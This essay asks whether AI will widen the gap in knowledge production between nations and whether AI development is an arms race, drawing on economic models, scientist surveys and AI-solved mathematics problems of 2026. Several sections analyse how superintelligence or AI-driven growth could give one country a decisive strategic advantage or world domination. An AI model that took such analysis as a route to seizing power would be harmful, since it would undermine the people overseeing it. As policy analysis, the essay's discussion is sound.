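# Could AI widen the gap in knowledge production between nations, and is AI development an arms race?

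## What a knowledge gap between nations is, and what it means to call AI a race

A knowledge gap between nations is a difference in how much new knowledge each can produce. Knowledge production means making new findings, proofs, designs and assessments, such as a chemist's compound, a mathematician's theorem or an intelligence analyst's judgement about where a rival has moved its missiles. Using existing knowledge is a separate ability, and a country can be good at one but poor at the other.

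Producing knowledge has long required many trained people, and a country that wanted more of them had to spend decades building schools, universities and laboratories. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do part of their work. Some people conclude that the few countries with the strongest systems will pull ahead of the rest. Many governments and companies also call AI a race, usually between the United States and China, that their own side has to win. People often make these two claims together, but a gap can widen even if no country is racing, and the lead that countries race for may turn out to be worth little.

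### Absolute and relative gaps

Suppose a leading country produces 100 units of something and a follower produces 50, and AI raises the leader to 200 and the follower to 110. The absolute gap, or the difference between their outputs, has grown from 50 to 90, even though the follower has more than doubled its output. The relative gap has shrunk, because the follower now produces 55 per cent as much as the leader instead of half. If the follower had reached only 80, it would still have gained, but its output would have dropped to 40 per cent of the leader's. When the relative gap widens like this, the follower loses power or income compared with the leader, even while its own people live better.

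Both gaps opened at once in the industrial revolution. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their national product per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent, according to figures from economic historians collected in Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Russians were slightly richer by 1890, but their incomes had fallen by nearly half or more relative to those in Britain and Germany. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 per cent in 1900, when Europe had 62 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land.

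Which gap matters depends on what the knowledge is for. A new drug cures patients in countries that had no part in finding it. A secret way into an enemy's computer networks is useful only while the enemy does not know about it. Economists tend to reason from cases like the drug. In *Competitiveness*, Paul Krugman (1994) called concerns about nations' economic competitiveness "almost completely unfounded". Strategists reason from cases like the network, since an army is strong or weak only by comparison with other armies.

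### From AI to national advantage in three steps

The argument for a widening gap is that AI substitutes for many skilled people, the systems that do so are concentrated in a few countries, and this concentration gives those countries a lasting advantage.

Substitution, meaning that AI does a task people would otherwise have done, is unusually powerful because software can be copied. Each new researcher needs some twenty years of education, but a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) allows. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI systems could in this way become far more numerous than people as well as more capable. A bottleneck, a part of the work that AI does not speed up, could limit the gains. If AI finishes four fifths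 of a project instantly and people need as long as ever for the remaining fifth, the project goes at most five times faster, however many copies are running.

AI development is concentrated in a few countries because chips, data centres and electricity are expensive. Janet Egan of the Washington think tank CNAS, interviewed for CNAS's *AI and Policy, Both Foreign and Domestic* (2026), describes a two-horse race between the United States and China because investment levels are so unequal. She also thinks hardware is easier for governments to regulate than data and algorithms, which cross borders easily. James Lewis of CEPA, another Washington think tank, denies that either side can cut the other off, since a country with weaker chips can link more of them together or find workarounds in software. Even if few countries develop AI models, many can use them. A model from one country may be sold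 in a hundred others, or its developer may publish the trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run.

Most sceptics focus their criticism on the last step, from a lead to a lasting advantage. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that knowledge about AI leaks through published papers, researchers who change employers, espionage, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017; OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Sometimes a competitor only needs to know that something can be done. OpenAI kept the methods behind its first "reasoning" model secret, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival four months later.

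Arbel and Tokson also give the best counterexamples to the leak argument. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the finest chips have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on know-how that nobody has fully written down. Frontier models (the most capable at a given time) depend on methods that spread, but also on chips made in such factories. The leak argument is therefore much stronger for methods than for compute.

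A country with a lasting lead still has to turn it into wealth or power. Lewis complains that discussions of AI skip the difficult steps between the technology and national strength. The 2025 essay *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* warns that the United States could reach the frontier first but lose the broader contest through lack of diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and countries after its invention. The industrial figures partly support this. The countries that pulled ahead were early adopters of machinery, and they included Germany, although the first steam-powered cotton mills were British.

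Any step of the argument can fail even if the others hold. AI might replace thousands of researchers but be available to anyone who can pay to use it. One country might own every strong system, but its rivals might catch up within a year. Or a country might keep its lead for decades, but in systems that do too little of the research to matter. Because the argument depends on every step, it can be no more likely to hold than its least likely step.

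### What people mean by a race

RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned a set of papers on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most valuable tasks. The editors did not prescribe a definition of "race", and the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) do not share one. The editors also cite an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five races between the United States and China alone. Three meanings of "race" are worth separating when judging cases.

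An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military power in response to each other, with no fixed end point. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 test, which requires two or more comparable states to raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and to do so because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. On Wallace's figures, military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year. In an arms race, growth passes 10 per cent and can reach 25 per cent, which doubles a budget in just over three years. Britain and Germany before 1914 are a classic example, as are the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

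Scharre concluded that AI did not qualify. American defence spending on AI research was about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is now out of date. Military budgets also exclude most of the spending on AI, because companies fund most of its development and build for their customers. Scharre counts this as further evidence against an *arms* race, but it is weaker evidence if an army can use the same commercial model for intelligence or hacking.

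In a winner-take-all race, whoever crosses the finish line first gets all or most of the prize. A commentary published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes AGI as such a race, in which the winner's monopoly lasts almost forever and second place is fatal. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI has no finish line like planting a flag on the Moon, only capabilities that keep accumulating. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) adds that victories in the nuclear and space races neither lasted long nor meant much.

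The atomic bomb complicates that reply. Sam Roggeveen (2026) writes in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that who had the bomb first in 1945 mattered enormously, because the Second World War would have ended differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built it before the United States. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. On this account, the advantage of being first depends partly on politics, specifically on whether the rivals are already fighting for survival when the technology arrives.

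In ordinary competition in innovation, such as that between carmakers or drug companies, firms gain from being ahead, followers still make money, customers everywhere benefit, and the rankings keep changing. Arbel and Tokson put AI in this category. They think an American lead is worth having, but no different in kind from a lead in any other global industry. Lewis agrees that the contest is largely commercial and would measure it by revenue and market share.

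None of this settles how countries behave, since people can race even when there is nothing to win. AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes whether people are racing from whether their incentives really form a race. The distinction matters because people give "we must win" as a reason to impose large risks on others and to give up on coordination with rivals, and it is a good reason only if the incentives do form a race.

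### The security dilemma and decisive strategic advantage

A state can get into an arms race without wanting one. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Robert Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself tend to make other states less safe. A state that fears attack builds up its forces. Its neighbour sees the forces but not the motive and builds too, which the first state takes as proof that its fear was justified. This can happen without an aggressor, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Charles Glaser, 1997) explains that even states with compatible goals can end up in competition and at war. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany pursued it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered without either side gaining much.

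The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, observe that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so a data centre for drug discovery may look from outside just like one for cyber attacks. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race makes the dilemma worse, because each side then sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and a reason to invest more itself.

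The idea of a decisive strategic advantage makes AI look like a winner-take-all race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The level required depends on what rivals have, according to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, and may be much higher than the power to destroy. Roggeveen quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang on two ways that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work, might provide such an advantage. It might cripple an enemy's command systems by cyber attack, or keep improving itself until no rival could catch up with its owner in science.

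In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's chapter applied the definition to the Manhattan Project. One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world with its first few atomic bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived losing most of its industry in 1941 and 1942 and would have survived losing a few cities. Grace remarked that the bomb might have been enough for the United States, which was already a large part of the world, but not for any small group. Rough arithmetic supports her. A country with a quarter of world output has to triple it to match everyone else combined, while a company with a billion-dollar budget would have to multiply its output tens of thousands of times.

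The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in the same discussion, saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless capabilities changed very fast, especially by surprise. Speed matters because it determines how large an advantage a lead in time gives. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every week, the same lead makes the leader 67 million times as capable. This is why people are interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Arbel and Tokson accept that it could produce a durable lead, but they doubt it will, because they expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the final limits.

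Even a vast lead in AI might not be decisive against a rival with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that no AI could reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's arsenal in one strike, partly because nobody could test such an attack beforehand. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, replies in effect that a government might attack if it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, whether or not that advantage was possible.

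### The position in December 2026, and four questions

The strongest public models in December 2026 are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind, which fits Wang's judgement a year earlier that China was behind "but not by years". Most countries have no frontier developer. Frontier development is thus highly concentrated, while use of the models is much less so, but neither fact shows how much skilled work the models replace or how long anyone's advantage lasts. Judging that requires looking at particular cases and asking the same four questions of each.

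- How much human work did AI replace? The useful measure is people or hours, set against the work that people still had to do, such as checking the result.
- Who had access? The finding and the system that produced it can have different answers: a company may publish a proof to the whole world and keep the model that found it to itself.
- How long did the advantage last? This is the lag, the time a follower needs to match a capability the leader already had, and publication can cut it to nothing.
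- Does a race describe what happened, and if so, was it an arms race, a winner-take-all race or ordinary competition?

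## The "country of geniuses" argument: one system in place of many researchers

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known version of the claim that one AI system could do the work of a whole research community. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of copies of a single model. The model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, use a computer as an office worker does, and work alone on a task for days or weeks. The chips used to train it could then run the copies. Amodei expected the computing clusters of about 2027 to run millions of them, each reading and acting at ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies could work on separate problems or together on one, like the staff of a company.

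### The limits Amodei lists

Amodei did not expect these geniuses to transform the world immediately. Extra intelligence may add little to a task that also depends on something scarce, just as extra pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei calls the benefit of extra intelligence the "marginal returns to intelligence" and names five things that can limit it. Cells and laboratory animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better forecaster could predict only a little further ahead. People add limits through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Finally, physics limits how fast a signal can travel and how much computing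 fits on a chip.

Most of these limits loosen with time. A clever enough researcher may replace a test on live animals with one in a dish, design a better instrument, or show a government how to run trials faster. Amodei therefore expected the other limits to slow progress more at first than later, and guessed that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That tenfold acceleration is huge, but far less than one might expect from the number of geniuses.

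*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, accepts this framing but predicts slower progress than Amodei does, because it treats human imperfections and existing laws and institutions as tighter constraints.

By January 2026 Amodei thought such AI might be only one or two years away, though possibly much further, and was writing more about danger than about cures. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. A million copies working at fifty times human speed would do as much work. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that such a country may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei in an interview why China and America can't both have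 one. If both did, the gap would open between those two countries and everyone else, and neither would necessarily dominate the other.

### Aschenbrenner's version: AI research first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the copies would instead start with AI research. A company whose models could replace its own engineers would use millions of copies to find better training methods, and might make a decade of progress in a year or less. The improved models would then work on the other sciences, industry and weapons. Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less because the smarter models would run into the same five limits.

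A short lead would be worth more if a country used AI for AI research first, because capability would double faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), uses estimates that AI software improvements are currently equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and that automating the research would make this three to six times faster. At four times the present pace, a country would get eight doublings in a year, a 256-fold improvement. A rival that still relied on human researchers would get two doublings, a fourfold improvement, and would end the year 64 times behind unless it could copy some of the leader's methods.

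Part of this automation has already happened. At the start of 2026, AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But programming is only part of AI research. If it took up half of the researchers' time, handing nine tenths of it to AI would save 45 per cent of their time and make research at most about 1.8 times as fast. People would still have to decide which experiments are worth running, and wait for the chips to run them.

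### How many people a cluster is worth

Whether a data centre could really stand in for tens of millions of people depends on the exchange rate between computing and labour. Damon Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, puts it at about 3×10¹² operations for each second of human time, on tasks that AI can do at all. A cluster delivering 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the peak output of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would therefore match

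10²⁰ ÷ (3×10¹²) ≈ 3.3×10⁷

or about 33 million people, which is not far from Amodei's 50 million. The cluster also works nights and weekends. A person with a 40-hour week is at work for less than a quarter of its 168 hours, so in terms of full-time jobs the figure is nearer 140 million.

Other exchange rates between computing power and people give far smaller populations. *Compute as People* uses the prices of AI services and chips to estimate that half an hour on one H100 equals an hour of expert labour. At that rate, the same cluster would be equivalent to 200,000 people. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* assumes that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which lowers the population to 100,000.

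The rate used to convert chips into people can reverse a conclusion. *Compute as People* estimates that the world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, equal to at most 8 million people, and concludes that AI is small compared with a billion human knowledge workers. At Binder's rate, the same chips equal 1.3 billion people, which is more than the number of human knowledge workers.

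Much of the difference may be due to timing. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls 169-fold in two years, which is almost exactly the gap between half an hour of H100 time and Binder's figure. Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman's study, also points out that the number of AI chips has been doubling about every year, which the human population cannot do.

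All these conversions count only tasks that AI can already do. A cluster that can match 33 million programmers may be unable to replace a single laboratory technician. The conversions also count every copy as an additional independent worker, but copies of one model are trained on the same data and tend to make the same mistakes, so the millionth copy adds less than a millionth independent person would. In practice, chips run well below their peak speed, and paying customers compete for them. Above all, some work has to happen in sequence over a year, and adding more workers cannot compress it into a day.

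### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The earlier example of a project that AI speeds up by at most five times is a case of what computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes a year. AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does that share *s* times faster. The automated part now takes *f*/*s* of a year and the rest still takes 1 − *f*, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

| Share of the work automated (*f*) | AI 10 times faster than people | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
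|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI does 80 per cent of the work, increasing its speed from ten to a hundred times that of people raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8 times. If it does 99 per cent of the work at the higher speed, the overall speed-up is 50 times. Amodei's tenfold acceleration of biology therefore requires AI to take over at least 90 per cent of the work, measured by the time it takes now, even if AI does its part instantly.

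By the same numbers, having some strong AI matters much more to a country than having the strongest, as long as people still do a good part of the work. Suppose the leader's AI is a hundred times faster than people and the follower's is ten times faster. With 80 per cent of the work automated, the leader's research moves only 1.35 times as fast as the follower's and 4.8 times as fast as that of a country without any AI. With 99 per cent automated, it moves 5.5 times as fast as the follower's and 50 times as fast as that of the country without AI.

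The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. A chemist with predictions that take almost no time might screen a million compounds on a computer and make only the ten best, instead of the hundreds the old method required. That would shorten the slow part of the project too. But AI can also add to the slow part, since somebody has to check what it produces.

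### What working scientists report

Nobody knows the value of *f* for science as a whole. Some of the best evidence so far is in *AI in Science* by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), a September study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The researchers sampled 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, catalogued more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein shapes, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They sorted all three datasets by the same list of scientific tasks.

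Nearly half of the surveyed scientists use AI every day. On average, they reported saving just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years towards later steps, such as physical experiments and data collection.

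This is roughly what the formula predicts when AI speeds up the early steps of research but not the later ones. A growing backlog has some benefit, since a scientist with more hypotheses can pick better ones to test. But the time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and some of the saved time goes to checking AI's output. Codreanu told Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89 per cent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. Hall adds that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

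OpenAI's data also show that scientists' use of AI is concentrated in part of their work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for instance by asking the AI to check or revise its answer. Even so, 98 per cent of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study describes OpenAI's own users, who are not a cross-section of science. The same limitation applies to Google's Gemini data and Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which covers 207,000 research sessions.

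The average also hides large differences between fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and Binder finds that mathematicians and AI systems resolved well-known open problems at dozens of times the historical rate in the six months to December 2026. But a biologist with a prediction about a protein still has to make the protein and test it in living cells. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

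If AI makes hypotheses easy to generate everywhere, the capacity to test them may become the scarce resource. The advantage then goes to countries with the necessary laboratories, instruments and patients, and these are mostly the countries that already lead in science. Automated laboratories might relieve this shortage, but they can be prohibitively expensive. Codreanu and colleagues also find that AI use in science is geographically concentrated and rises with the size of a country's scientific workforce, so at least for now, AI adds most in countries that already have many scientists.

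### From faster research to national dominance

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines the most ambitious route from better AI to national power, in which the leading country gains a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. Forethought calls the piece speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

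The argument starts from how economies grow. Growth has recently been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years, and two countries that grow at the same rate stay the same relative size. AI and robots that could do all mental and physical work would change this. A country could spend its output on making more workers, which would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. The simplest equation for this is

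Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback. Take one country with an output of 2 and another with an output of 1, and set k at 0.01, so that they begin by growing at 2 and 1 per cent a year. After 25 years the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one, after 40 years six times, and after 49 years 51 times. In year 50 the equation gives an infinite output, so it can describe a real economy only for a while.

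Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much. Binder (2026) does, and in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses data on American industry to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further breakthroughs.

Countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could join together and outgrow it. To be sure of outgrowing the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks AI could take the United States that far, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (A quarter cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American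 to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 per cent.) The precedent is weak, because a country's share can grow eightfold only if it starts below an eighth of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips require steps all over the world. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still be ahead, and if its economy doubled every year, it would soon recover. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

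The objection that worries Forethought most is diffusion, in which followers copy technologies that the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI might speed this up. American companies would have plenty of AI to sell, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are in other countries. Workers in a German factory might therefore use an American model to learn to build better robots, and the robots, along with much of the knowledge of how to make them, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales.

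Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. It thinks the most likely form is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The members might hesitate for fear of being left behind later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave behind the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

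One reply to the diffusion objection is that if AI systems did the research inside one company, few people would know enough to leak its methods, and a rival that caught up after six months might find the leader's industry already out of reach. This reply works better for laboratory secrets than for products, because a rival can take apart a robot or distil any model it is allowed to use.

Sytsma modelled this disagreement mathematically, using two economic blocs. One begins with a temporary lead in AI technology, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. Each gap can shrink through imitation or grow through feedback, for example when a richer bloc buys more hardware. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start. In about half, the leader ended up at least 100 times richer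 than the follower. In 96 per cent of these extreme cases, the technology gap was self-reinforcing, as it would be if AI were improving AI.

These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma randomly picked the rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself from a range of −0.30 to +0.50, so about five eighths of the simulations assumed from the start that it would grow. The upper limit assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra progress in software survives leaks and imitation. The simulations are more useful for comparing mechanisms. When a bloc had become five times richer, strong measures to hold back its technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases where the technology gap did not grow by itself, but in only 12 per cent of the cases where it did.

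### Human and organisational limits, and the replies

Some critics think that discussions of runaway leads overlook how slowly societies adopt any technology. The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make this case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the founding statement of a research organisation called STABL. They regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, and they described even technologies of that importance as "normal".

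Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find drug candidates much faster, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They think the analysis should then ask whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers, rather than conclude, as many people do, that AI will change little. Amodei similarly argues that limits loosen with time. The two sides disagree mainly about what loosens the limits and how fast. Amodei gives much of the credit to more intelligence, while Kapoor and colleagues credit institutions, which have to decide to change.

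Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI research is close to full automation. AI has improved quickly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had frontier AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence against Aschenbrenner's first step, though only for the agents of mid-2026. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

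Slow institutions limit how much a country can gain from AI, but they do not necessarily narrow the gap between countries. If drug trials took ten years everywhere, they would hold back the leader and the followers alike. But countries differ in how quickly their regulators, hospitals and companies adapt, so the country that built the best model may not gain the most from AI. A follower using open-weight models could overtake the leader if its approvals were faster.

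Institutional limits are also weakest in some of the fields that matter most for power. A new medicine needs the cooperation of patients, doctors, regulators and insurers. A government agency that wants AI to look for flaws in a rival's software needs a model, some chips and a small staff, and it can quickly test whether an attack works. AI research falls between the two. A laboratory needs nobody's approval to try a new training method, but it needs scarce chips, and someone has to judge which experiments are worth running.

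## Mathematics in 2026: who produced the results and who could use them

Mathematics is the field in which AI has most clearly replaced expert research. A mathematician needs no laboratory, patients or permits, and a computer can check a finished proof. AI can therefore do nearly all of the work, and the bottleneck formula allows the largest speed-ups in such cases. In the summer of 2025, the best models matched gifted teenagers at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026, AI had helped to resolve some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

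### A third of the best-known problems in six months

A count of solved problems tells us little if the problems are unimportant. In October 2025 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the problems were so obscure that few people had noticed the solutions were already in the literature. To avoid counting such cases, Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians write about them, using the titles and abstracts in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical papers.

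By this measure, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to December 2026. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four.

| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Speed-up per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
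| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

Mathematicians used to resolve about 1 per cent of these problems a year, so the 95 in the right-hand count represent more than 25 years of progress at that rate. The figure for the top ten rests on only five problems, and Binder suggests it may reflect luck or the extra effort that companies put into famous problems. The ranking also measures attention, which is not quite the same as importance. But the overall rate would remain extraordinary even if several of the proofs turned out to be wrong.

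In Binder's larger sample, explicit counterexamples, where one object disproves a general statement, made up one in five AI solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with one in four of the solutions that people found over the past decade. This does not support what some mathematicians had suspected, that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

### What a solution costs

Binder estimates that finding a solution took 2.7×10¹⁹ computer operations on average and cost about $110. Translating the solution into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, took about 2.3×10²⁰ operations and cost $940. A human solution would take at least as much work as one research paper, and many famous problems would take far more. Binder puts one paper at 0.37 years of full-time research. For a mathematician paid $100,000 a year, that is $37,000, or 35 times the cost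 of the AI's solution and formal proof together.

If a working year is 2,000 hours, these figures imply that AI used about 10¹³ operations for each second of human time it replaced. That is about three times the rate Binder found for other tasks, so replacing human time in mathematics does not take unusually little compute.

All these estimates are uncertain because the companies publish little about the computing they use. The average for solving comes from nine problems, whose costs differ 50-fold, and the average for formalising comes from 49. OpenAI's own figures are similar. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the company's announcement of 1 August that the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for ten results would cost about $2,000, or $200 each. Xinzhiyuan's *数学大爆炸！OpenAI 一夜攻克722个数学难题，准黎曼猜想已被证明* says that OpenAI reported an average of three hours of model time for most of a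 much larger batch in October.

A few problems cost far more. The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI resolved it in September 2026 by running 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model to Solve First World-Class* (2026). Binder puts the cost at $2.7 million, about 24,000 times the average. That is only about $3 per agent per hour, but few university departments could have paid the total.

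The averages also leave out failed attempts. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two of them, or 3 per cent. If it used its whole budget, each success cost about $10,000, nearly a hundred times Binder's average. This was a harder test than most, because Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty and the system also had to write the Lean proof. Even so, $10,000 is less than a third of the mathematician's salary for one paper.

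The figures also exclude the cost of training the model, which can be billions of dollars. Binder leaves this out because companies train their models mainly for programming and other paid work, and mathematical skill is largely a side effect. That is reasonable for estimating what one more theorem costs OpenAI. But a country that wants to produce such results independently must pay for training too, because the $110 price is available only to someone who already has the model.

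### The Riemann hypothesis, and who held the models

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who has worked at Anthropic since 2024, released a proof found with internal versions of the company's Claude models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

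The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to read, but a computer could check the steps. People still had to confirm that the Lean statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof rested on no hidden assumptions. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day.

Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the proof took. The blogger Grey Enlightenment argues in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) that the computing was central to the result and limits what individuals can hope to do with AI. This is plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, given what Navier–Stokes cost, but it does not hold for mathematics as a whole. Most of the solutions whose cost Binder could work out would fit within a $200-a-month subscription, provided that the subscriber could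 use the same model.

Usually the subscriber could not. Most of the best-known results of 2026 came from models that only their developers could use at the time.

| Result | Announced in 2026 | Country | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | 19 July | United States | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| Ten results in mathematics and computer science | 1 August | United States | Internal version of Astra (OpenAI), released later |
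| Navier–Stokes problem | September | United States | Internal OpenAI model |
| 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems | 6 October | United States | Unreleased OpenAI model |
| Three-dimensional Ghys conjecture | 15 October | China | Intern-S2 (Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | United States | Internal Claude models (Anthropic) |

OpenAI's progress shows how quickly an internal model can pull ahead of public ones. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the company began training the model that resolved Navier–Stokes on 28 August. By 21 September, less than four weeks later, the same model had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems.

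Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Its AlphaProof Nexus system solved nine open Erdős problems, according to Qilu Yidian's *AI又双叒攻克数学了？* (2026).

### The first major problem solved with a Chinese model

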